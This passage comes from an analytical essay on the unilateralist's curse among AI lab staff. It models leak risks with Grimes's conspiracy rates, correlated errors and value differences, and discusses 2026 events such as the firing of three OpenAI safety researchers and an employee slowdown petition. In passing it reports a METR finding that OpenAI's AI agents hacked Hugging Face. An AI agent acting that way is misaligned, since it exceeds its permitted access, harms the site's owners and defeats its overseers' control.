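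The rates are very uncertain. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the agency's whole staff, and Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. With 300 people, the estimated rate would be 100 times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out a bias that makes the estimates too high: Grimes could only sample secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many have not. It isn't clear which bias is larger. Hagen also argues that the cases are too different to share a rate, because the Tuskegee researchers published their work in scientific journals, while Edward Snowden had to take extraordinary risks to expose PRISM.

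People can also disclose a secret without exposing it. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Hagen notes that little came of this until Snowden provided proof. Grimes's figures therefore measure the rate of successful disclosures, and attempts must be more frequent.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader's comment, pointed out that some of its curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes had used the number of participants at the end of a period as though it had applied throughout. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk as the number changes. The main results did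 not change because they had assumed a constant number. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected method but keeps the lowest rate from 2016, so it adds no evidence about how often people talk.

Without the correction, the equation overstates the risk at a growing company because it counts all current staff as having been there from the start. If Anthropic's staff grew steadily from 940 to 5,300 over 21 months, the lowest rate gives a 1.8% chance that someone exposed a secret known to all of them. The uncorrected equation would give 3.7%.

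If each member of a constant staff of 5,000 independently has the same chance of exposing a secret each year, the yearly risk of exposure is 2% at Grimes's lowest rate and 71% at his highest. His own equation would give 51% at the highest rate, because it caps expected exposures at one a year however many people know the secret. With either method, the range is too wide to help a company decide how many people to trust.

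Still, the cases can test the model's assumption that agents are naive, meaning that each acts on any positive estimate. Suppose that exposing the Tuskegee study was worth +1, which is surely too low. If just ten naive agents had known about it, the chance that all ten stayed silent would have been about one in 100 million. Yet the study went on for 25 years after it became unethical. Peter Buxtun made several attempts to expose it before he succeeded, and Hagen describes a group of Black professionals who sent an editorial to two national newspapers without result. These few attempts in 25 years are still far fewer than the formula predicts.

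People who hold secrets evidently need more than a slightly positive estimate before they act, whether because of fear, loyalty or respect for the law. Suppose each employee acts only if her estimate is above 3. With 5,000 people, the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 is then 15% instead of near certainty, the same as for an action worth −4 in the first table. The risk still rises with N along the same curve, but it starts much lower. The drawback is that a group of five would take an action worth +1 only 11% of the time.

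### What a record without incidents shows

A company that has had no leaks has some evidence that its risk is low, and that evidence is stronger the more people could have leaked something and the longer they could have done so. If each person has a yearly chance r of causing a leak, the chance of no leaks among N people over T years is (1 − r)^(NT). Setting this equal to 5% gives an r of about 3/(NT), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/(NT) is a 95% upper bound on the yearly chance per person.

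Medical researchers use the same reasoning for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the bound as 3/n when none of n patients has suffered a particular effect, and *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a more general formula for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

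Suppose that 200 people at a company have been able to release model weights for three years and none has done so. That is 600 person-years, so the upper bound on the chance of a release is 0.5% per person per year. With 200 people, this allows a 63% chance of a release in the coming year. If there were twice as many people, the bound for each person would halve, and the bound for the group would still be 63%. Only a longer record without a release lowers the group's bound, to 45% after five years and 26% after ten.

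The record is even less reassuring if access is about to spread. If the company gives 1,000 people the same ability next year, three clean years with 200 people are compatible with a 99% chance of a release that year. Pooling the records of ten companies with the same clean history would give 6,000 person-years and lower the upper bound for one company's 200 people to 9.5% a year, but only if the companies' staff, controls and secrets are alike. Ruling out even Grimes's lowest rate would take about 730,000 person-years without an incident, or 5,000 people for nearly 150 years.

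These are upper bounds, and the real risk may be far lower. But the record may also be worse than it looks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report of none, and a company should do the same for leaks. Its incident log won't include an employee who quietly copied a file last year and hasn't yet published it. And if employees rarely change their minds, three years of restraint by the same 200 people are closer to 200 independent tests than to 600. Their restraint is then decent evidence about those people and that secret, but weaker evidence about new staff.

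The bound is weakest as a guide to a new situation, because it averages over the situations that arose during the record. If no document in those three years seemed worth leaking to anyone, the company has learned little about what its employees would do with one that did. A modest change in how good the action looks could also raise the risk a great deal. The bound from the ten companies is 0.05% per person. If a year counts as a single decision and errors are normally distributed, that is the chance that a person wrongly takes an action worth −3.3. If alarming news made the action look better by 1 to everyone, without changing its true value, the chance per person would rise to 1.1%. The risk that at least one of 200 people acts would rise from 9.5% to 89%.

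Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat changed his mind about disclosing a dangerous discovery. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible, and realised that this could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere could release similar information. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and that disclosure was now in the public interest, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His silence before the war would not have reliably predicted what he did once it began, and the same war was changing the calculation for every other physicist who knew.

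## Whether employees' errors are independent

Other physicists who followed the same news as Rotblat could easily have shared his mistake about the German threat. The calculations so far don't account for this, because they treat errors as independent. If employees tend to make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them takes a harmful action is lower, but asking colleagues for advice is also less useful.

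### Agreement and shared error

People with independent errors can still hold the same opinion. If a leak's true value is −6, all 1,000 people who could make it will almost certainly agree that it is harmful, because they are all correct. Their estimates will cluster around −6, but knowing that one employee put the value half a point too high would not help us predict whether the next one did too.

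Employees can agree often over a long period without sharing errors. Suppose two employees judge a series of possible leaks whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and their errors are independent and also have a standard deviation of 1. Their estimates will have a correlation of 0.5 because both employees are tracking the same true values. If their errors also had a correlation of 0.5, their estimates would have a correlation of 0.75. An observer who didn't know the leaks' true values couldn't tell from the estimates how much of the agreement came from shared errors.

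People's errors can be correlated even if they have never spoken to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls it a tempting mistake to assume otherwise, because common causes can make judgements alike. If a test report contains a faulty measurement, two engineers who have never met may both overestimate a leak after reading it.

### What colleagues have in common

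The encyclopedia's examples of common causes include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and surroundings that affect everyone's judgement, such as noise or heat. At a lab, much of the shared evidence is in internal documents. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) describes Dietrich and List's result that even a very large population of voters can't be more reliable than the few unreliable sources they all rely on. Similarly, if 500 employees know about a danger only from one evaluation, adding another 500 readers doesn't correct a flaw in it.

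Hiring probably makes employees' errors more alike too. Safety researchers come from a small field in which many have already worked together, and someone convinced that a lab does more harm than good is less likely to apply there. Its staff may therefore share a generous view of its leaders, and if that view is wrong, they may all underestimate the value of the same leak.

These circles extend beyond a single company. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, called it a moment of alarm and resigned days later, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The report may have been accurate, but a mistake in one like it could mislead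 people at several labs at once.

Internal debate is harder to classify because it can make employees' errors both more alike and smaller. If 1,000 employees with independent errors all adopted the average of their estimates, they would share one very small error. If they all adopted the opinion of one confident colleague instead, they would share her error at its full size. Debate is more like averaging when people bring their own evidence to it, and more like copying a colleague when they mostly repeat what they have heard.

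Other features of a lab make employees' errors less correlated. Because teams keep secrets from each other, two employees may know different things about the same project. Employees also have different specialities. A security engineer may accurately judge how a rival would use a stolen method but misjudge how the public would react to it, while a policy specialist may do the reverse.

How much employees' errors overlap therefore depends on the action, as N does. Suppose the value of a leak depends on how dangerous a model is, what competitors would do with the information, and how governments would respond. Suppose also that employees' errors on these three questions are equally large and unrelated to one another. If everyone relies on the same report to judge the danger but answers the other two questions independently, a third of the variance in their errors about the leak's value comes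 from the report.

### Splitting the error in two

The model can allow for this by dividing each person's error d into a common part and a personal part:

d = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × e

C is the part of the error that all employees share, and e is the part that is independent for each employee. Both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation ρ is the share of the variance in employees' errors that comes from C. The square roots make the variances of the two parts ρ and 1 − ρ, which sum to 1, so each employee's total error still has a standard deviation of 1. Each employee is therefore as reliable as before, whatever the value of ρ.

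Once C is fixed, the remaining errors are independent, and the original formula works again with an adjusted threshold. Averaging over the possible values of C gives the chance that at least one person wrongly acts:

P = 1 − average over C of F((−V* − √ρ × C) / √(1 − ρ))^N

With 1,000 people, an action worth −3 and a ρ of 0.5, both square roots are about 0.71. If C is zero, each person needs a personal part above 4.24 to favour the action, and the chance that anyone among the 1,000 has one is 1.1%. If C is +2, the typical employee values the action at about −1.6. Each person then has a 1.2% chance of favouring it, and at least one almost certainly does. Values of C that high are rare, though. Averaged over all values of C, the chance that somebody favours the action is 17%.

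The table gives results for the same 1,000 people and the same action at other correlations. It also gives the typical error of the group's average estimate and the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that someone wrongly acts | Typical error of the group's average | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0.03 | 1,000 |
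| 0.1 | 55% | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.71 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 6% | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 1.00 | 1 |

If ρ is 1, everyone has the same estimate, so the group behaves like one person and the unilateralist's curse disappears. A correlation of 0.5 removes most of the risk for this action but much less of it for milder harms. With 1,000 people, the chance that someone acts is still 65% for an action worth −2 and 96% for one worth −1.

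Giving more people access also remains dangerous when their errors are correlated, though the risk grows more slowly. At a ρ of 0.5, the chance that someone takes the action worth −3 is 6% with 100 people, 17% with 1,000 and 29% with 5,000. With independent errors, those figures were 13%, 74% and 99.9%.

Correlation concentrates mistakes in fewer cases without changing the average number of mistaken people, which is 1.35 out of 1,000 for this action at any ρ. When at least one person wrongly favours the action, about two do on average if errors are independent, and about eight do if ρ is 0.5. Dissuading one of them or removing her access would then often fail to prevent the leak, because several colleagues have made the same mistake.

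Correlated errors also make the group more likely to miss a good action. At a ρ of 0.5, five people all fail to take an action worth +1 about 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.01% when their errors are independent, because whatever made one of them too pessimistic has usually affected the others.

### Why colleagues stop correcting each other

An employee tempted to leak a file might ask coworkers what they think. Bostrom and colleagues treat sharing data and reasoning as a first line of defence against the curse, and it works extremely well when errors are independent. Averaging people's estimates cancels out their individual errors but not the errors they share. If the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.5, the average of 1,000 estimates still has a typical error of about 0.71. If the leak is worth −1, that average will still wrongly be positive 8% of the time, half as often as one person's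 estimate.

Most of the benefit also comes from the first few people. With a ρ of 0.5, the typical error of the average is 0.87 for two people, 0.77 for five and 0.74 for ten, so asking the other 990 hardly helps. Asking them may still make the employee much more confident, because the disagreement she can see among her colleagues reflects only the personal parts of their errors, not any mistake they all share.

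*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha 1991, published 1992) addresses the same problem for voters. As Pivato states the 1992 result, a very large group with correlated errors can still reach the right answer by voting if the average covariance between its members' errors is small enough. Covariance measures how far two people's errors move together, and it equals their correlation when every error has a standard deviation of 1.

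The reason is easiest to see for an average of estimates. The variance of a group's average error is

1/N + (1 − 1/N) × the average correlation between pairs

As N grows, the 1/N terms shrink towards zero, but the average correlation between members' errors does not change. A large group therefore corrects its mistakes only if most pairs of members have weakly correlated errors. Close friends who always agree do little harm if each friend's errors are only weakly correlated with those of most other employees.

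Suppose the 1,000 people are in 50 teams of 20, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each team and none between teams. About 2% of pairs are teammates, so the average correlation is 0.015, and the typical error of the company's average is 0.13. The company then has the equivalent of about 62 independent judgements, compared with two when everyone shares half their error. An employee should ask somebody outside her team, since 19 teammates tell her little more than one does.

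Ladha's average correlation determines how well such a group does when it pools its estimates, but not how likely one member is to act alone. In the company with 50 teams, the chance that somebody takes the action worth −3 is 39%, but it would be 70% if the same small average correlation were spread evenly over every pair of employees. Estimating the risk of lone action therefore requires knowing who shares errors with whom.

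Later theorists mostly reached moderate conclusions about correlated groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small ones. Kaniovski (2008) found that when jurors' votes are positively correlated, adding members can make the jury worse until it passes a certain size. In the model used here, an extra estimate never makes the average worse, because everyone is equally reliable and every pair is equally correlated, but counting votes ignores how strongly each person feels.

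Secrecy limits whom an employee can consult. Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing information may itself be the action in dispute, which is a serious obstacle at a lab. The people least likely to share her errors are usually outsiders, and she may not be allowed to show them the evidence. Anthropic recently agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to Hindustan Times, but excluded some categories of information, including model architectures, because they might leak. An Anthropic employee worried about an architecture would therefore have to seek advice inside the company.

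### Seeing others act

Employees can also copy each other, which makes later judgements depend on earlier ones. Copying matters when employees hear each other's opinions before anybody acts, or when an action comes in parts, as when one person discloses a document and others must decide whether to disclose the rest. It doesn't matter after a single irreversible leak, because there is nothing left to copy.

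Suppose every part of a leak has the same unknown value, good and bad leaks are equally common, the true values of leaks again have a standard deviation of 1, and employees' errors are independent. The first employee acts because her estimate is positive. The second can't see her estimate, but he can infer that it was above zero, which is evidence that the leak is good. If he weighs this evidence correctly, he will join in unless his own estimate is below about −0.84. For a leak whose true value is −1, his chance of wrongly acting rises from 16% to 44%. A third employee who sees both act, and knows that the second saw the first, will wrongly join in about 60% of the time.

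The second and third employees are right to treat a colleague's decision as evidence, and would do better on average by doing so. But if the first employee was wrong, her error has now affected the other two, and an outsider who sees all three act might believe they had reached the same view separately.

A second employee who treats a colleague's decision as evidence is assuming that the colleague had evidence of her own. If both formed their opinion from the same memo, he learns little from her decision, and treating it as fresh evidence counts the memo twice. This mistake is hard to avoid because an employee who watches a colleague leak something often can't tell what the decision was based on.

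Researchers on voting have modelled this sort of contagion with an urn. Suppose it starts with three white balls for the correct answer and one black ball for the wrong one. Each voter draws a ball, votes by its colour, and puts it back with another of the same colour, so every vote makes similar votes more likely. A single voter is wrong 25% of the time, and a majority of a very large group is wrong 12.5% of the time. Adding more voters won't reduce that further, because the early draws have a lasting effect on the mix of balls. Pivato reports that, in general, a group modelled by this kind of urn does better than one individual but never becomes infallible.

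Pivato's own results on networks and debate are more encouraging. If a group's judgements are good enough to begin with, deliberation doesn't spoil them as long as nobody has too much influence over the others, and correlations through a social network do little harm if the network isn't too densely connected. A lab probably doesn't meet these conditions, since a chief scientist's opinion can reach everybody in an afternoon and a safety team may be small enough for every member to know all the others. However, Pivato also cites work by Estlund showing that, under certain conditions, opinion leaders make a majority more reliable.

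### What a petition can show

A petition called Pacing the Frontier offers some evidence about how opinions cluster inside a lab. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. Wang had coined the term "pacing". Hindustan Times describes what appears to be the same document as a letter from staff at major AI developers, calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up.

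The petition shows that 394 people at one company were willing to endorse a common position on a question that bears directly on many drastic actions. That makes fully independent judgements less plausible, but we can't infer ρ from the signatures. All 394 may have signed because the petition was right, because they had read the same alarming evidence, or because they saw respected colleagues sign. Employees who agree that AI development should slow down may also disagree about whether a particular action, such as leaking a secret, would do harm.

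A survey that only asked employees for their views would not show whether their errors are shared. To measure that, a lab would need to ask questions whose answers later become known. For example, it could ask staff to forecast the results of safety tests and check whether people on the same team erred in the same direction. This would only measure errors about tests, though, and employees' errors about what happens after a leak might be more or less correlated.

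### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak and, according to Hindustan Times, suspected the three of passing information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

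OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to its work with METR. OpenAI said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, a private messaging app, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's investigators had found that some of the researchers' chats with Greenblatt were set to delete themselves.

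The researchers dispute this. In their letter, they deny being the source for The Information and say they don't know who was. They say they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their effort to get companies to agree on limits to models that humans can't monitor. They also told the Journal that they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the story.

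Each also gives a separate account of their own conduct. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

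The case shows how closely connected people with access to a lab's secrets can be, though it can't count as an example of drastic action because the facts are in dispute. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that companies should preserve the ability to read a model's written reasoning. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at the company had written a similar proposal.

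If the three had each been deciding whether to take the same action, their shared history would be a reason to count them as fewer than three independent judgements. For an action worth −1, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly taking it. The chance that at least one of three people does so is 40% if their errors are independent, 32% at a ρ of 0.5 and 23% at a ρ of 0.9. As advisers to one another, the three would be worth 1.5 independent judgements at a ρ of 0.5 and barely more than one at 0.9. Asking Greenblatt would add less than asking a stranger, because his ideas had already reached the group, although he saw the question from outside the company.

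The argument for counting them separately is that they did different work. Korbak dealt with outside investigators, Balesni negotiated across companies, and Wang helped run the programme that produces arguments about whether a system is safe. They would have had different evidence about, for instance, how an outside group handles secrets or how rival companies respond to warnings. The conduct they describe also involves three different decisions, about messages to METR, a written proposal and an email account, so it isn't obvious that they were estimating the value of the same thing.

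Others also held the main belief they shared. Leaders from OpenAI and other major developers co-signed the 2025 paper, and OpenAI's research leaders say they still agree that preserving the ability to monitor models needs an industry-wide commitment. So people can agree with their employer about the danger and still end up in a bitter dispute over who may discuss it with outsiders.

If the researchers' denial is true, their shared project also gave all three the same reason not to leak. An error in that reasoning would have made them all too cautious at once, but they may instead have agreed because the reasoning was sound. The public record isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. It doesn't establish who gave The Information its story or whether Greenblatt ever received anything confidential, and it contains nothing the three wrote about the value of a leak before discussing it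 with each other. Without such early, separate judgements, nobody can tell how much of their thinking was shared, and some messages that might have helped were set to disappear.

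## Whether employees share the same values

If employees each judged a possible leak privately, before talking to anyone, their judgements could differ without anyone being wrong. Two people can agree about everything the leak would cause and still disagree about whether it should happen, because they care about different things.

The unilateralist's curse model assumes that every employee wants the action taken if and only if it serves the common good, and that they all mean the same thing by the common good. If they all knew V*, the action's true value, they would agree on what to do, so any difference between their estimates must come from error.

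An employee who sells a secret violates the model's assumption that everyone shares the same values. So does one with an unusual idea of the common good, but she is harder to notice because she would explain herself in much the same words as her colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues face the same difficulty with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They think some vetoes reflect national interests and others a different estimate of the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. A government might make that argument because it believed it or because it wanted to protect an ally.

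### Common and private values

The winner's curse disappears when values are purely private. A dealer who outbids every rival for a raw diamond has some evidence that she overpaid, but someone who wins an auction for dinner with a celebrity has learned only that the other bidders wanted it less.

Suppose the five engineers with the confidential file have private values. They all know exactly what a leak would cause, but they value it differently, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of them favours the leak is 58%, the same as when they shared values and made errors. The engineer who leaks the file in the original example would regret it if she learned the truth, but this one wouldn't, because she already knows it.

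Adding people raises the risk of a leak in both cases, so a count of leaks can't show whether the unilateralist's curse caused them.

### What employees disagree about

Some disputes at a lab are about facts. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes a July 2026 open letter in which more than 50 companies defended open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies argued that these models also help defenders, while the Center thinks attackers generally gain more. Two engineers who both want as few successful attacks as possible could disagree about releasing a model's weights because they differ on this question, and good enough evidence about attacks would settle their disagreement.

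Other disputes are about moral weights, such as how bad extinction would be. Suppose two researchers agree that disrupting a project would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points but would also delay new medicines, causing 20 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the lower risk saves eight million lives on average. A researcher who counts only those lives will oppose the disruption. Her colleague thinks extinction is ten times as bad as eight billion separate deaths, because it would also end everything humanity might go on to do. He therefore values the lower risk as much as saving 80 million lives, and supports the disruption. They disagree about how bad extinction is, which no discovery about AI or medicine would settle.

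Employees can also disagree about whose interests count. An engineer who cares more about Americans may value a leak to a foreign company differently from one who cares equally about everyone, even if they agree about its effects. Lab staff seem to disagree about national advantage. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the July petition's signatures and comments, includes comments from one OpenAI employee who wants the United States to keep its edge in AI and another who wants an international effort that isn't tied to any country.

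These comments don't establish whose interests either employee cares about, because someone who cares equally about everyone could still want the United States to lead. Willison reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's, which could be bad for people everywhere. To separate concern for everyone from a preference for one's own country, one could ask an employee whether she would still want her country to lead if another country's lead would be just as good for the world.

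Loyalty and money also make employees' values differ. An employee whose savings are in company shares has a reason to oppose a leak even if it would benefit everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people could leak, the leak's true value is −3, and loyalty or shares lower its value to each of them by 1. The chance that someone leaks then falls from 74% to 3%. If 100 of them are contractors with neither shares nor much loyalty, the chance is 15%, mostly because of the contractors. Shares might also lead an employee to believe wrongly that a leak would do harm, which is an error in her estimate as well as a difference in values.

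It is often unclear whether people disagree about facts or values. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Their statements could reflect a disagreement about a fact, such as whether Anthropic's work makes a catastrophe less likely, or about a moral question, such as whether it is wrong to take part in something so dangerous even if others would do it less carefully.

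### Adding values to the model

The model can include differences in values by adding a personal term, b:

estimate = V* + b + d

Here d is the person's error, as before, and b is her value difference, meaning how much more or less than V* the action would be worth to her if she knew all its effects. Employees no longer agree on what the common good is, so V* now needs a standard, which in the examples below is the values of a typical employee.

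Suppose 1,000 people could take an action worth −4, and each makes an independent error in estimating its value. If they all share the same values, the chance that someone acts is 3%. If ten of them value the action 2 points higher than the rest do, the chance is 23%. Those ten alone would produce a 21% chance, and the other 990 alone a 3% chance.

The table shows what happens with other value differences, and what happens if better information halves everyone's errors.

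| Extra value that ten people place on the action | What it is worth by their standard | Chance that someone acts | Chance if errors are halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 3% | close to 0% |
| +1 | −3 | 4% | close to 0% |
| +2 | −2 | 23% | 0.03% |
| +3 | −1 | 83% | 21% |
| +5 | +1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A small minority can therefore account for more of the risk than everyone else combined. The ten people with an extra +2 raise the average value employees place on the action by only 0.02, so even a company that knew this average exactly could miss most of the risk.

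### Mistake or conflict

If one of the ten takes the action, she may have made a mistake, or she may want something her colleagues don't. It was a mistake if she wouldn't have acted knowing all the effects. An employee whose values add 2 to the action's worth wouldn't have, because it is still worth −2 by her own standard. Her values made the mistake easier, since an error of 2 was enough to mislead her, while a typical colleague would have needed an error of 4. But better information would almost certainly have prevented it.

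The extra +5 makes the action worth +1 to her, so she would take it even with perfect information. Halving her errors raises the chance that she acts from 84% to 98%. Giving her more evidence would therefore make the outcome worse by her colleagues' standard.

An employee may favor drastic action that her colleagues oppose because she has overestimated its value or because her values differ from theirs. Since she may be mistaken, she should question her estimate, look for evidence she lacks and take her colleagues' doubts seriously. This doesn't resolve a difference in values, because even if she has judged the effects correctly, her colleagues can object that she is imposing her values on everyone affected. To answer that objection, she would have to leave the decision to a procedure that people with different values could accept as fair, such as a vote or a legal process, though they might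 still disagree about who should have a say in it.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a form of deference that suits this kind of conflict, in which people "comply in action, defy in thought," following the group's decision without changing their minds. However, they designed their rules to remove a bias caused by errors, and a rule can do that without being fair. One of their examples lets the tallest person who could take the action decide alone. If employees share values, this works surprisingly well, because the company relies on one ordinary judgement instead of giving 1,000 people a chance to act on a mistaken one. If their values differ, the decision follows the tallest person's values for no good reason.

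A majority vote is fairer. It helps people who share values find the right answer by cancelling out their errors, but when values differ, the result also reflects what most of them want. If only ten of 1,000 people would favour an action even with perfect information, they will lose the vote, but losing doesn't show that they misjudged the action's effects.

One objection is that moral disagreement may itself involve error. If there is a correct answer to how bad extinction would be, his colleagues' disagreement is some evidence that the researcher who considers it ten times as bad as the deaths alone is wrong. His different values may then be part of his error, and humility would be appropriate after all.

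This is a reasonable argument for being modest about unusual moral views, but it doesn't fully justify using the model when employees' values differ. The worked examples assume that errors average zero, and nobody knows whether moral errors do. A whole society can share a moral error for centuries, because nothing exposes it the way a dry well shows an oil company that it bid too much. The argument is also weak for an employee who is only protecting her savings, because she may know that her interests differ from everyone else's.

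### When values and errors both differ

Most real disagreements probably involve both values and errors, in which case part of the unilateralist's curse remains. Suppose the value differences among 1,000 employees are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that people differ in values as much as they err. For an action worth −4, the chance that someone acts rises to 90%, from 3% when everyone shares the same values. If everyone then learned exactly what the action would do, the chance would fall back to 3%, because hardly anyone has values unusual enough to want it.

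Most of the risk in this example therefore comes from people whose values and errors push them in the same direction. On average, the action's value to someone who favours it is 2.2 higher than its value to a typical colleague, and she overestimates that value by another 2.2. Neither her values nor her error alone would have led her to favour it. She could truthfully say that her values differ from her colleagues' and still be making a mistake by her own standard.

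The curse can also operate within a group that shares unusual values. The ten people who place an extra +2 on the action are in the same position as any ten people considering an action worth −2, so there is a 21% chance that at least one will wrongly take it. Each can learn from the restraint of the other nine, who share her values. She learns less from an ordinary colleague's restraint, because even if he is right that the action is worth less than zero by his standard, it could be worth almost +2 by hers.

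### What the July petition shows

The largest public record of lab employees' opinions is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control.

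According to akrolsmir, the petition had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, the day it launched. Of these, 533 came from staff at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen companies.

This is strong evidence that many employees want governments to be able to slow AI development. It is much weaker evidence that they share values, because people with very different values could make the same request. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi praises the wording because people could sign without believing that development should slow down now, and without endorsing any particular view of how bad the risks are.

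Seventy people left public comments on launch day, and they disagreed on many points. An OpenAI employee wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. An Anthropic employee didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. A Google researcher warned that careless attempts to control the pace could do more harm than good. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, objected that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. The first three may disagree mainly about facts, but Drago's comment suggests that he also cares how widely power is shared.

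Support for the petition also doesn't imply support for drastic action. The signatories say that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and several commented that a slowdown would have to be collective. One Anthropic employee wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Someone with that view might badly want AI development to slow down and still see no point in disrupting her own company's work.

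### Employees who didn't sign

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening. He divided the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its AI company DeepMind. These figures are rough. LinkedIn listed 5,567 Anthropic employees, more than the 5,300 the company reported two months later, so its true share was probably slightly higher. The Google figure is harder to interpret, because people from other parts of Google also signed and Trask's employee count of 10,219 is far smaller than Google's workforce.

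About 90% of Anthropic's staff hadn't signed the petition when Trask counted. Some may have disagreed with it, but others may not have seen it, may dislike petitions, or may have agreed but kept quiet. If everyone who signed meant it, the share of Anthropic employees who agreed could have been anywhere from about 10% to nearly 100%. The signatories were also not a random sample. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and a chief scientist may own more shares than a junior engineer and have different values.

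Signing also carried little obvious risk at some companies. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei signed the petition, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee might have signed partly to please her managers, so a signature is weaker evidence of her values than it would be if the company had opposed the petition.

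In a 2024 letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and asked companies to stop banning criticism related to risk. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill, compared with 267 of the 1,134 launch-day signatories (24%) of the 2026 petition. The companies have grown and AI has advanced since 2024, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of an employer's approval. But it would be unwise to assume that nearly as many people would publicly criticise their employer as would sign a petition it supports.

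### Fears about unreleased models

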